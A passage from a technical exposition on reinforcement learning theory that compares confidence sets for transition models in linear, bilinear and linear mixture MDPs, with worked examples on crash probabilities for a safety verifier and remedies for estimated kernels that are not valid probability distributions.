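Suppose η = 1 and two equally likely actions have Q-values of 1 and 3. Their average is 2, but V is about 1.57, and the updated policy chooses the better action with probability 0.88. The difference of 0.43 works like an exploration bonus. It lowers the apparent loss of states where the actions differ most, and the recursion passes this reduction back to earlier states. For a fixed kernel, the updates at all states together solve one optimisation problem over occupancy measures, with a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Li and Tsuchiya can therefore bound the regret for all states together, which avoids the repeated counting. Their bound is of order √(HSAK) + d√(HS³K), which matches that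 of Li and colleagues.

The improvement comes entirely from how the algorithm updates its policy. The gap between the upper and lower occupancy bounds, summed over states and episodes, is still of order d√(HS³K), so the improvement doesn't give a tighter guarantee to a verifier who uses the confidence set. For a safety check, the verifier also has to replace the minimum over p with a maximum.

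## Bilinear models, and what is lost when the next-state features are unknown

In a linear mixture, regression on every next state pays for its accuracy with a factor that grows with the number of states. Part of the reason is that it treats each next state as a separate outcome. A learner who has features of the next state as well as of the state-action pair can group the outcomes. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space*, assume that the kernel has the form

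P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s') = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ φᵢ(s,a) ψⱼ(s'),

where the learner knows the d features φ and the d' features ψ, and only the d × d' core matrix M is unknown. This is the bilinear MDP.

Suppose N in the running example stands for 999,998 different states of normal operation, while G and C are one state each. Suppose the learner also knows that a system that moves to N is equally likely to land in any state in N. Then ψ(s') is (1/999,998, 0, 0) for every state in N, (0, 1, 0) for G and (0, 0, 1) for C. The rows of M are (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), so there are six unknown numbers, compared with two million without ψ.

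The model is a linear MDP whose unknown measures have the form μ = Mψ. Ayoub and colleagues point out that it is also a linear mixture MDP, with the products φᵢ(s,a)ψⱼ(s') as base models and the d × d' entries of M as weights. The products are rarely probability distributions. In the example, the product of the first feature and the crash feature puts weight 0.8 on C and none elsewhere. Ayoub and colleagues allow this because they define base models to include signed measures.

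### Regression on next-state features

Value-targeted regression would apply to this mixture, but it reveals only what the value functions depend on. Yang and Wang's algorithm, MatrixRL, regresses on the next state's whole feature vector. Let K = Σ ψ(s')ψ(s')ᵀ, summed over all states. For a next state s' drawn from P(·|s,a), the mean of the row vector ψ(s')ᵀK⁻¹ is

Σ φ(s,a)ᵀMψ(s')ψ(s')ᵀK⁻¹ = φ(s,a)ᵀM K K⁻¹ = φ(s,a)ᵀM.

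Each transition therefore gives an unbiased, noisy observation of φ(s,a)ᵀM, and ridge regression with λ = 1 gives

M̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σₜ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ψ(s'ₜ)ᵀK⁻¹.

In the example, K is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/999,998, 1 and 1. The target ψ(s')ᵀK⁻¹ is (1, 0, 0) for every state in N, (0, 1, 0) for G and (0, 0, 1) for C. The learner therefore regresses the category of the next state on φ.

The targets do not depend on any value function, so the noise has mean zero given the past and the proof needs no covering argument. Yang and Wang show that with high probability M lies in the ball

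‖Λ^½(M − M̂)‖_F ≤ √β,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The squared radius β is of order d, up to a logarithm and constants that depend on the features, and d' does not appear in it. Every matrix in the ball defines a whole kernel.

How tightly the ball constrains these kernels depends on ψ. Write w(s,a) for √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). For any function V with values between −1 and 1, the means under M and M̂ differ by

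φ(s,a)ᵀ(M − M̂) Σ ψ(s')V(s'), which is at most √β · w(s,a) · C_ψ,

if C_ψ bounds the length of the vector Σ ψ(s')V(s') for all such V. The largest difference over all these V is the ℓ1 distance between the two rows. A known ψ with a small C_ψ thus turns the ball into a total variation bound for every state-action pair at once. In the example the vector consists of the average of V over N, V(G) and V(C), so C_ψ is √3, and it would still be √3 if N had a billion states.

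This guarantee depends on ψ being correct. If half the states in N have a warning light on, the learner's ψ implies that the light comes on in half of all moves to N. If it actually comes on in one move out of twenty, the true kernel is not in the ball. The regression will never reveal this mistake, because the target is (1, 0, 0) whether the light is on or off. A verifier can test the assumption by counting how often the light was on in the same data.

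MatrixRL plans optimistically over the ball, or adds a closed-form bonus proportional to w(s,a). Its regret over T steps is of order dH²√T if C_ψ and the other feature constants do not grow with the problem. A kernelised version replaces the explicit features with similarity functions between pairs and between states, so the feature space may have infinitely many dimensions. An effective dimension, which measures how many directions the data can distinguish, then takes the place of d. With d features on each side, the mixture has d² weights, so the bound of Ayoub and colleagues becomes d²√(H³T). This is larger than dH²√T whenever d exceeds √H, although they write that their bound matches the one for MatrixRL in this setting.

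### Objectives that depend on the whole occupancy measure

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only expected rewards. In concave utility reinforcement learning, the objective is a concave function F of the occupancy measure q. F can be the negative squared distance to an expert's occupancy measure, a penalty on visiting a state beyond some limit, or the entropy of q, which rewards an agent for spreading its visits widely. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study such objectives first in bilinear MDPs and then in linear MDPs.

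A non-linear F cannot be represented by a fixed reward function, but its gradient at the current occupancy measure can serve as the reward for one policy update. Suppose q(C) is the probability of being in the crash state C at a particular step, and the objective includes the penalty −(q(C) − 0.05)² whenever q(C) exceeds 0.05. If q(C) is 0.0765, the gradient is −2 × 0.0265 = −0.053, so the next update assigns a reward of −0.053 to visiting C at that step. The learner has to know the occupancy measure to compute this reward.

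With a million states, estimating q entry by entry is hopeless. In a bilinear MDP, however,

q_h(s,a) = π_h(a|s) · ω_{h−1}ᵀ M ψ(s),

where π_h is the policy at step h and ω_{h−1} is the mean of φ(s,a) at the previous step. The learner already has an estimate of M, so only the d entries of ω_{h−1} are missing. If the policy visits the pairs with features (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) equally often at one step, then ω = (0.65, 0.35), and the crash probability at the next step is 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.0765.

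Lin and colleagues estimate ω in two ways. The on-policy algorithm runs N new episodes with the current policy in every round and averages the observed features. The off-policy algorithm runs one new episode per round and reuses all earlier ones. It can't simply average their features, because older policies produced those episodes. It defines g_t(s) as the expected feature vector at step h when an agent starts from state s at step t and follows the current policy. At t = h, this is a known average over actions. For earlier steps, the mean of g_{t+1} at the next state is linear in φ(s,a), just like the mean of a value function, so the algorithm can estimate g backwards from step h to step 1 with one ridge regression per step. It then estimates ω by averaging g₁ over the observed initial states.

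For the policy update, both algorithms estimate values by regressing the next state's value on φ, as LSVI-UCB does. This avoids MatrixRL's sum of ψ(s')V(s') over all states, but it requires the covering argument again. They use the estimate of M only for the occupancy measure.

The table shows how many episodes they need to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. G bounds how fast the utility at one step can change, L bounds how fast its gradient can change, and d_Π measures the size of the policy class. The example sets d, d', d_Π and H to 10, G and L to 1, and ε to 0.1.

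| Algorithm | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, on-policy | H⁸d(d² + d')(L + G)⁴/ε⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bilinear, off-policy | H⁴[G²d(d² + d' + d_Π) + L²d³(d² + d_Π)]/ε² | 10¹¹ |
| Linear MDP, off-policy | H⁴[G²d(d² + d_Π) + L²d⁶(d² + d_Π)]/ε² | 10¹⁴ |

The off-policy algorithms keep the policy within a limited class, which adds an error that more episodes do not remove. When ψ is unknown, the dependence on ε stays the same, but the term with L is larger by a factor of d³. For ordinary rewards L is zero, so that term disappears.

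### Sparse transition estimation

In a linear MDP the learner has no ψ, and the unknown object is the whole d × |S| matrix whose columns are the vectors μ(s'). Lin and colleagues call this matrix T*. They estimate it by regressing the one-hot vector of the observed next state on φ. The column of the estimate T̂ for a state s' is

T̂(s') = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ(sₜ,aₜ), summed over the transitions that ended in s'.

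If no transition ended in s', the sum is empty and the column is zero. The method is called sparse transition estimation because the learner needs to store only the columns for states it has seen, at most one per transition. The estimated kernel φ(s,a)ᵀT̂(s') is the one LSVI-UCB uses implicitly, except that here it is written out and fitted to the data from all steps together, because the true kernel is the same at every step.

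What is new is a confidence statement about the whole matrix. With probability at least 1 − δ/4, in all K episodes,

‖Λ^½(T̂ − T*)‖_F ≤ √β, with √β = C_T√d + 2√(d log(1 + KHC_φ²) + 2 log(4K/δ)).

Here C_φ√d bounds the length of φ(s,a), and C_T√d bounds the length of Σ V(s')μ(s') for every V with values between −1 and 1. The number of states does not appear, although the matrix has |S| columns.

Two steps of the proof explain why. The first concerns the noise, which for each transition is the one-hot vector of the next state minus the true row. Its squared length is

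1 − 2P(s'|s,a) + Σ P(x|s,a)²,

where s' is the state that occurred and the sum runs over all states x. This is at most 2 for any number of states, because the squared probabilities add up to at most one. Lin and colleagues then round the length up from √2 to 2. A transition has a fixed amount of noise to distribute over the columns, so more columns do not mean more noise in total.

The second step bounds the bias from the ridge penalty, which depends on the size of T*. If each state gets an independent random sign, +1 or −1, the cross terms average to zero, so the mean squared length of the signed sum of T*'s columns equals the sum of their squared lengths, ‖T*‖_F². Each signed sum has the form Σ V(s')μ(s') with V = ±1, so its length is at most C_T√d, and hence ‖T*‖_F ≤ C_T√d. This argument needs a bound that holds for every function V, like the one in the slides by Brantley and Kakade, not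 just a bound on the total masses.

A linear MDP yields a confidence set over whole transition models whose radius does not depend on the number of states. The claim that it supports only value-level guarantees is therefore too strong. The remaining question is how much the set constrains the kernels in it.

### One column at a time

For every state-action pair, the bound implies that the estimated row and the true row differ by at most √β · w(s,a) in ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. So no single entry differs by more than that, even for a state that never occurred. As Lin and colleagues note, a zero column does not mean that the state is impossible.

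Neu and Pike-Burke's set cannot bound the probability that the warning light is on, because the features are the same whether it is on or off. In the new set, the "light on" and "light off" states have separate columns, and the data give a bound on each column.

Lin and colleagues use the bound only in this column-by-column form. In the bilinear case, they control the ℓ1 error of the occupancy measure, using C_ψ to convert the bound. For linear MDPs, they remark that the same approach would sum the errors of all columns, and that this sum could grow with |S|. They avoid the sum by assuming that each entry of the gradient of F depends on a single entry of the occupancy measure, so they need to control only the largest column error.

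The assumption holds for entropy and for the distance to an expert. The analysis also allows each gradient entry to depend on at most D occupancy entries, if L is replaced by LD everywhere. This extension covers a safety penalty on the total probability of a group of bad states. With a thousand bad states in the group, D is a thousand times larger than with one, so the L² term in the number of episodes grows by a factor of a million.

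The estimated value functions also contain rewards computed from T̂, whose number of non-zero columns grows with the data, so a cover of all possible value functions would grow too. The proof therefore replaces T̂ with the true T* inside the rewards, which gives a class of functions that is fixed in advance and has a cover whose size does not depend on |S|. The learner does not know T*, but the column-by-column bound limits how much the replacement changes any value. To account for this change, the algorithm adds 2L√(kβ)·√(ω̂ᵀΛ⁻¹ω̂) to the coefficient of its exploration bonus in episode k.

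### From single states to events

Most safety properties concern events made up of many states. If two rows differ by at most r in ℓ2 norm, the probabilities they give to an event with m states differ by at most √m · r. The simpler approach in the section on LSVI-UCB runs a separate regression for each event and divides the failure probability among the events.

The table uses the pair with features (0.65, 0.35), after 10,000 visits to each of the pairs with features (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). There are a million next states. The table assumes that the confidence level is 95% at a single point in time and that both unknown measures are probability distributions. With Lin and colleagues' constants, √β is 11.3 and r is 0.080.

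| Events covered simultaneously | From the ℓ2 bound | From separate regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Every single next state | ±0.080 | ±0.035 |
| Every event with up to 10 states | ±0.25 | ±0.068 |
| Every event with up to 100 states | ±0.80 | ±0.17 |
| Every event | no information | no information |

With a million states, the separate regressions give better bounds throughout, even though they have to cover about 10⁵³ events in the second row. Their bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of states, while the ℓ2 bound does not change. For single states, with these constants, the ℓ2 bound is better only above roughly 10⁸⁰ states. Black-and-white images of 17 by 17 pixels already offer more possibilities than that, but in such spaces a verifier seldom wants to know the probability of one exact state.

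The error over all events together depends on the ℓ1 distance, which can be as large as √|S| times the ℓ2 distance. With a million states, an ℓ2 error of 0.01 gives an ℓ1 bound of 10, which is vacuous because two distributions are never more than 2 apart. Very different distributions can in fact be this close in ℓ2. The uniform distributions on the two halves of a million states, used as base models in the previous section, have a total variation distance of 1 but an ℓ2 distance of only 0.002. A row of zeros is within 0.001 of the uniform distribution on all the states. If any of these four rows is the estimate, a set that allows ℓ2 errors of up to 0.01 contains all four.

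When ψ is known, as with the three categories of the running example, the same data and constants give an ℓ1 error of at most √3 × 0.080, or a total variation distance of at most about 0.07. This bound holds for all events over the million states. A learner without ψ in effect uses the one-hot vector of the state as ψ. The vector Σ ψ(s')V(s') is then V itself, whose length can be √|S|, so C_ψ is 1,000 instead of √3.

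Rows concentrated on few states avoid the factor √|S|. Suppose the estimated row has all its mass on m states and the true row lies within r of it. Because the true row's entries sum to one, it has at least 1 − √m · r of its mass on those states, and the total variation distance is at most √m · r. With m = 10 and r = 0.01 that is 0.032, for any number of states. This is of limited help in a linear MDP, because the rows span a space of at most d dimensions. If every row has its mass on at most m states, the system can reach at most dm states in total, so a large environment in which each action leads to only a few states needs many features.

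### No estimator can avoid the factor

Even an estimator designed to control the ℓ1 error directly has a worst-case error that grows with |S|. The linear MDP whose only feature always equals 1 is again an example, because learning its kernel means learning one distribution over |S| states. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss* (2014) shows that the minimax rate for n draws, the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve, is of order √(|S|/n) once n is at least of order |S|.

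Observed frequencies achieve this rate. The frequency of a state with probability p has an expected error of at most √(p/n), and these errors sum to at most √(|S|/n) over all states. No estimator achieves a better rate. Suppose the states are paired, and the members of each pair have probabilities (1 + γ)/|S| and (1 − γ)/|S|, with a coin toss deciding which member gets the larger one. A pair receives about 2n/|S| of the draws, and the learner needs on the order of 1/γ² of them to tell which member is more likely. If γ is about √(|S|/n), the learner will get a fixed share of the pairs wrong, which gives an ℓ1 error of order γ.

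For a million states, an ℓ1 error of 0.1 thus takes on the order of 100 million draws. An ℓ2 error of 0.1 takes about a hundred, since the expected squared ℓ2 error of the frequencies is at most 1/n. After 10,000 draws, the typical ℓ2 error is at most 0.01. If all states are equally likely, the learner has seen about 1% of them by that point, and the ℓ1 error of the frequencies is about 1.98. The ℓ1 bound of 10 is uninformative because 10,000 draws are too few to estimate the distribution accurately in ℓ1.

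In the tabular case with d features, the d measures can be unrelated distributions, and each visit provides information about only one of them. Learning all d measures to ℓ1 accuracy ε then takes on the order of d|S|/ε² visits. With d = 10, a million states and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of a billion visits. Knowing φ does not reduce this number, because φ contains no information about the next state.

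Even if a verifier is given a finished model and only wants to estimate how far one of its rows is from the true one, the number of draws she needs grows almost in proportion to |S|. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (2017) cites a result of Valiant and Valiant for the case in which the supplied row is uniform. With a number of draws of order |S|/ln|S|, which is about 72,000 for a million states, the worst-case error in estimating the distance is still a constant.

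These lower bounds also cast doubt on one claim about MatrixRL. Yang and Wang state a second regret bound, of order d^{3/2}H²√T, under a weaker condition on ψ. They give one-hot ψ as an example that meets the condition with constants equal to one. The model is then a linear MDP over a finite state space with no knowledge about next states. But their proof uses a bound on the ℓ1 error of each row that does not depend on |S|, and the minimax rate rules out such a bound in general.

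The proof incorrectly bounds the ℓ1 norm of xᵀY, where x is a vector and Y a d × d' matrix, by the length of x times the sum of the lengths of Y's d rows. If d = 1, x = 1 and Y's single row has |S| entries equal to 1/√|S|, the row has length 1 but its entries sum to √|S|. The inequality holds with the sum of the lengths of the d' columns instead, but the radius of the confidence ball must then be √(d'β) rather than √(dβ), which brings back the factor √|S| for one-hot ψ. The bound under the stronger condition uses the Frobenius norm and does not have this problem. Lin and colleagues adopt that condition in their definition of a bilinear MDP. LSVI-UCB shows that regret free of |S| is still possible in linear MDPs.

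## Estimated kernels that are not probability distributions

Least-squares estimates of a transition kernel can have negative entries or rows that don't sum to one, even when the true kernel is valid, because the regression doesn't rule this out. A value-level guarantee can still hold for such an estimate, since it concerns only the predicted means. But a verifier who wants to simulate the model, or search a set of models for the worst case, has to account for the invalid probabilities.

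### Negative and missing probability

Suppose the learner in a linear MDP has seen two transitions. A pair with features (1, 0) led to N, and a pair with features (0.5, 0.5) led to C. For a pair with features (0, 1), ridge regression with λ = 1 gives −0.091 for N, 0 for G and 0.364 for C, which sum to 0.273.

The penalty again accounts for the missing 0.727. The entry for N is negative because (0, 1) = 2 × (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) lies outside the range of the data. Without the penalty, the regression fits both observations exactly and gives N a weight of −1 and C a weight of 2, which sum to one but are even less like probabilities.

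As data accumulate, the penalty matters less and the sum approaches one, but negative entries are more persistent. With a million next states, many will have occurred only once, and if that occurrence followed a transition with negative weight, the state's entry is negative.

In the running example of a linear mixture MDP, the weights (1.1, −0.1) give the row (0.93, 0.079, −0.009), which sums to one but has a negative crash probability. Ordinary data can produce these weights. Suppose 100 visits to the pair produce 93 moves to N, seven to G and no crash. Least squares on the next states, with weights that must sum to one, then gives almost exactly (1.1, −0.1). If the first simulator is right and each visit has a 1% chance of a crash, the probability of seeing no crash in 100 visits is 37%.

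### Simulation and planning

A simulator cannot draw a next state with probability −0.009. It can instead sample from the absolute values of the weights, rescaled to sum to one, and correct for the change by multiplying each run's result by a positive or negative factor. But if the weights are −1 and 2, their absolute values sum to 3, so this factor can triple in size at every step. After ten such steps, each run's result is multiplied by plus or minus 59,049, and the average over any feasible number of runs is mostly noise.

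Planning by backups needs no samples, but errors can grow in the same way. If the value function is too low by ε at N and too high by ε at C, a backup with weights −1 on N and 2 on C is too high by 3ε. Over ten steps, the error can again grow by a factor of up to 59,049. The actual growth depends on which rows the other steps use. For example, if N has features (1, 0), C has features (0, 1) and the system can leave C, the error at C grows from ε to 3ε, 7ε and 15ε, reaching 2,047ε after ten steps.

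LSVI-UCB avoids this explosion although its implicit model is often invalid. For a fixed policy, let U be the value functions computed with the estimated kernel P̂ and V the true ones. At every step h,

V_h − U_h = P(V_{h+1} − U_{h+1}) + (P − P̂)U_{h+1}.

The first term averages the later error under the true kernel, which cannot enlarge it. Errors therefore add up over the steps rather than multiply, as long as P̂ accurately predicts the means of the computed functions U. The confidence statement for LSVI-UCB covers the functions the algorithm computes, and the cap at H keeps them in range. A learner who knows only that P̂ is accurate for the true functions V has to write the difference as P̂(V_{h+1} − U_{h+1}) + (P − P̂)V_{h+1}. This form applies P̂ to the later error, which can triple it.

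### Pseudo-MDPs

Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues (2014) study planning with such kernels directly in *Pseudo-MDPs and Factored Linear Action Models*. A pseudo-MDP is a decision process whose transition kernel consists of signed measures, which need not be probability distributions. A factored linear model is the special case in which P̂(s'|s,a) = ψ(s,a)·ξ(s'), the form of a linear MDP with an estimated and possibly invalid ξ in place of μ. The least-squares model that Yao and colleagues derive is the one implicit in LSVI-UCB, but without the ridge penalty. Planning with it requires values only at the observed next states.

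They work with discounted problems, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value for some γ below one. Solving the model means finding a value function that the discounted backup leaves unchanged. If the absolute weights in every row sum to at most one, each backup shrinks the distance between any two value functions by at least a factor of γ, so repeated backups converge to a single solution. With weights of −1 and 2 this can fail. Take γ = 0.9, the features above for N and C, and a reward of 1 per step in C and 0 in N. Then V(N) = 0, and V(C) = 1 + 0.9(2V(C) − V(N)) has the solution −1.25, although no reward is negative. Repeated backups from zero do not even find this solution, but grow without limit. (At one point the paper prints the condition with the absolute value around the whole sum, and weights of −1 and 2 would pass that version.)

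Grünewälder, Lever and colleagues (2012), in *Modelling transition dynamics in MDPs with RKHS embeddings*, enforce the condition by dividing each weight by the sum of the absolute weights in its row. Their method is ridge regression with similarity functions in place of explicit features. In the example with the penalty, −0.091 and 0.364 become −0.2 and 0.8. This is still not a probability distribution, but backups now converge. For finitely many states, they prove that the rescaling has no effect in the limit of large data if the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate. They also show that the resulting policy loses at most

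2γ/(1 − γ)² × (a + 2b + c)

in value. Here a is the error from stopping after finitely many backups, b is the distance from the optimal value function V* to some function in the chosen space, and c is the largest error in the estimated means of that function. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 180. The algorithms they print use the weights without rescaling, so the proof covers a slightly different method.

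Yao and colleagues give two examples in which rescaling does harm. In one, a system in state 1 stays there with probability 0.01 and earns a reward of 1 if it does. Otherwise it moves to state 2, where it earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, the value of state 1 is about 0.01. A model that omits the move to state 2, so that the row sums to 0.01, gives exactly this value. Rescaling the row to sum to 1 makes staying certain and raises the value to 10. In the other example, the same distortion causes the planner to choose a policy with a value of about 91, while the best policy has a value of 190.

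A safety check can go wrong in the same way. The row (0, 0, 0.048) gives the correct crash probability and zero for every other outcome, but after rescaling it predicts a certain crash. Yao and colleagues constructed their examples by hand, so the examples show only that harm is possible, but they also report that imposing the constraint during the fit gave better results than least squares followed by rescaling. If a pseudo-MDP satisfies the constraint, its optimal policy loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the model's error at V* or at the model's own optimal value function, whichever error is smaller.

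Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, weaken the constraint. They split the model into two maps. R compresses a value function into a list of numbers, such as its values at the observed next states, and Q turns this list into predictions for every state-action pair. Their main result needs three conditions:

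1. Compressing the larger of two functions gives the larger of their compressed versions, R(max(U, V)) = max(RU, RV). Reading off values at selected states meets this condition, and in finite dimensions the only other linear maps that do so multiply such values by non-negative constants.
2. A backup restricted to the compressed list does not enlarge differences.
3. The norm of Q is some finite number B.

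Planning then converges on the compressed list, and one more backup extends the solution to all states, even if a backup over all states can enlarge errors. In the two-transition example without the penalty, the list is (V(N), V(C)). Suppose every pair available in N and C has features between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), where the estimated rows are valid, and only a pair in G has features (0, 1). The conditions then hold with B = 3. The invalid row can triple an error once, at G, but no row in the model puts weight on G, so the enlarged error does not affect the values of other states.

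The policy's loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the model's error at its own solution, a factor of 18 instead of 180 at γ = 0.9. The planner knows that solution, so she can estimate the error from fresh data. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári also prove bounds in weighted norms, which give less weight to errors in states that the system rarely visits. These bounds suit an agent that maximizes reward, but they are riskier for a verifier, which most needs accuracy in crash states that the system should rarely visit.

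All these results limit how much reward a policy loses. They do not turn the entries of P̂ into probabilities.

### Repairing the estimate

The smallest fix leaves the kernel unchanged and clips each predicted mean to its possible range, such as [0, 1] for a probability. The true mean lies in that range, so clipping never moves the prediction further from it, and every value-level guarantee still holds. But the clipped predictions may not all come from a single kernel. In the two-transition example with the penalty, the predicted probability of a crash is 0.364, but the predicted probability that the system moves to any of the three states is only 0.273.

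Setting negative entries to zero and rescaling the row produces a distribution, but one without a confidence statement. The linear MDP's row becomes (0, 0, 1), which makes a crash certain on the basis of a single crash at a different state-action pair. The mixture's row becomes (0.922, 0.078, 0), which makes a crash impossible. No weights on the two base models can produce this row.

A verifier can instead replace each row with the closest probability distribution in ℓ2 distance. The true row is a distribution, and projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point of that set, so the row-by-row ℓ2 bound of Lin and colleagues still holds. For the mixture, the projected row is (0.9255, 0.0745, 0), and its ℓ2 distance from the true row falls from 0.112 to 0.105. But projection does not preserve bounds for individual events. In this example, the error in the goal probability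 rises from 0.033 to 0.0375. With many states, projection also spreads the missing probability thinly across them. If the linear MDP had a million next states, projection would move about 64% of the probability to states that never occurred.

In a linear mixture it is better to repair the weights than the rows. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver*, need a valid model because they pass it to an arbitrary planning program. Writing φ(s'|s,a) for the vector of base-model probabilities, they choose the θ that minimises

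(θ − θ̂)ᵀΛ(θ − θ̂), subject to Σ_{s'} θ·φ(s'|s,a) = 1 and θ·φ(s'|s,a) ≥ 0 for all s, a and s'.

The true weights satisfy the constraints, so the repaired weights are at least as close to θ̂ as the true weights are. Whenever the confidence ellipsoid contains the true weights, it also contains the repaired ones. Because the valid weights form a convex set, the repaired weights are also at least as close to the true weights as θ̂ is, in the same norm. An ellipsoid of the same size and shape around the repaired weights is therefore still a valid confidence set.

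Measuring distance with the Gram matrix Λ makes a large difference, because it penalizes changes to θ̂ most in the directions the data have determined. Suppose 10,000 visits to the pair in the running example produce 480 crashes, and the crash indicator is the only regression target. With λ = 1, ridge regression gives θ̂ = (0.012, 0.239), which predicts the crash probability correctly, but the weights sum to only 0.25. In ordinary distance, the closest valid weights are (0.387, 0.613), which imply a crash probability of 0.127. Their distance from θ̂ in the norm given by Λ is 7.9, so they are well outside the ellipsoid, whose radius is 2.7. In that norm, the closest valid weights are (0.798, 0.202), which are almost the true ones and keep the crash probability at 0.048.

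### Intersecting the confidence set with the valid kernels

A verifier who wants a worst case can remove from the ellipsoid all weights that give an invalid kernel. The true weights are never removed, so the smaller set contains them whenever the ellipsoid does. This step needs no data and does not increase the failure probability δ. If no weights remain, either the ellipsoid did not contain the true weights or the base models cannot represent the environment.

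The set of valid weights need not be the simplex, which is the set of non-negative weights that sum to one. In the running example, the weights (1 − θ₂, θ₂) give a valid row at the first pair whenever θ₂ is between −0.053 and 3. At the second pair, the simulators predict (0.70, 0.30, 0.00) and (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), which narrows the range to 0 to 1.5.

The table shows the range of crash probabilities at the first pair when these constraints are applied to the earlier case, in which 10,000 visits with a goal-based target left the direction (1, −1) undetermined.

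| Set of weights | θ₂ | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid alone | −1.54 to 2.54 | −0.28 to 0.49 |
| Ellipsoid, valid row at the first pair | −0.05 to 2.54 | 0 to 0.49 |
| Ellipsoid, valid rows at both pairs | 0 to 1.5 | 0.01 to 0.295 |
| Ellipsoid and simplex | 0 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.20 |

The second pair tightens the bound at the first, even though the agent has never visited the second pair. The last row is correct only if the environment is an average of the two simulators. If the verifier knows only that some weights reproduce the environment, the weights (−0.5, 1.5) remain possible and the bound is 0.295.

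If the base models are not probability distributions, the simplex can exclude the true weights. In the tabular construction, for example, each weight is one transition probability, so with three states and two actions the true weights sum to six rather than one.

Checking validity exactly requires one inequality per (s,a,s') and one equation per (s,a). With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is ten million inequalities in d unknowns. Chen and colleagues formulate the repair as a quadratic program when the state space is finite. For infinite state spaces, they suggest grouping states, or using the simplex when the environment is a true average of the base models. A verifier can also drop some of the constraints, which enlarges the set, so the guarantee still holds but the bound is looser.

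Intersection works for linear MDPs too. The true measures satisfy Σ_{s'} φ(s,a)·μ(s') = 1 and φ(s,a)·μ(s') ≥ 0 for every state-action pair and next state, so the verifier can add these constraints to the matrix confidence set of Lin and colleagues. The problem stays convex but has d × |S| unknowns. The measures themselves can still take negative values. If all features lie between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), then μ₁(C) = 0.07 and μ₂(C) = −0.04 are allowed, since the crash probability ranges from 0.048 at the first endpoint to 0.015 at the second.

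Given value-level bounds, the verifier can keep every probability distribution at each state-action pair that gives each function in a list a mean within the error bound around its estimate. Every row in this set is a probability distribution, even if the estimated row at its centre is not. The sets of plausible rows in Neu and Pike-Burke have this form.

### Likelihood sets

A verifier can consider only valid kernels from the start and rank them by likelihood. The kernel with weights θ has log-likelihood L(θ) = Σ log P_θ(s'ₜ|sₜ,aₜ), summed over the observed transitions. A likelihood set contains every valid kernel whose log-likelihood is within some β of the maximum.

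*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) combines maximum likelihood estimation with optimistic exploration. It proves that the resulting algorithm finds near-optimal policies from a polynomial number of samples in a wide range of problems, including some where the agent only partially observes the state. This bound on samples does not limit the computing time.

For any fixed valid kernel, the ratio of its likelihood to that of the true kernel has a mean of at most one, however the agent chose its actions. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ/m. For a list of m candidate kernels that includes the true one, β = log(m/δ) is therefore enough. When θ varies continuously, the verifier can average the likelihood over a distribution of θ chosen in advance. The ratio of this average to the true likelihood also has a mean of at most one, so with probability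 at least 1 − δ the true θ satisfies

L(θ) ≥ log(average likelihood) − log(1/δ).

In a linear mixture, each term of L is the logarithm of θ·φ(s'|s,a), which is concave in θ. The weights that satisfy the inequality therefore form a convex set, and its intersection with the set of valid weights is also convex. The restriction to valid kernels is essential because, without it, multiplying all the weights by ever larger numbers would raise the likelihood without limit.

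Suppose 10,000 visits in the running example give 8,400 moves to N, 1,120 to G and 480 to C. If the verifier averages uniformly over θ₂ from 0 to 1 and sets δ = 0.05, the likelihood set puts the crash probability between about 0.041 and 0.055. When the weights must sum to one, the ellipsoid based on Hoeffding's lemma gives an interval of ±0.022, about three times as wide. The likelihood set is narrower because it accounts for the low variance of rare events.

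The likelihood set also fixes the problem of base models that spread their probability over many states. In the earlier example with a million states, it needs about 220 visits to determine θ₂ to within 0.1, while the ellipsoid needs about five billion.

In a linear MDP the log-likelihood is concave in the unknown measures, but the class of all valid measures is too large for a useful likelihood-based confidence set. Suppose the only feature always equals 1, the true distribution is uniform over a million states, and 1,000 visits lead to 1,000 different states. Giving each observed state a probability of 1/1,000 maximizes the log-likelihood, at about 6,900 above that of the true distribution. A set of all distributions within β of the maximum therefore contains the truth only if β is at least about 6,900. That set also contains a distribution that gives 99.9% probability to a crash state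 that never occurred and splits the rest evenly among the observed states, because it has the same likelihood as the true distribution.

The verifier has to restrict the measures beforehand to get a useful set. If μ is known to be one of a million candidates, β is only about 17 at 95% confidence. Known next-state features ψ also restrict the measures, since they leave only the matrix M to estimate.

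### Multinomial logistic transitions

Hwang and Oh (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation*, replace the linear form with one that is valid for every parameter:

P(s'|s,a) = exp(θ·φ(s,a,s')) / Σₓ exp(θ·φ(s,a,x)).

The sum runs over the states x reachable from (s,a) in one step, so the learner has to know which states these are. In the running example, scores θ·φ of 0 for N, −2.01 for G and −2.86 for C give the true row. The crash probability becomes 0.018 if the estimated score for C is too low by one, and 0.121 if it is too high by one. No error in the score can make the probability negative.

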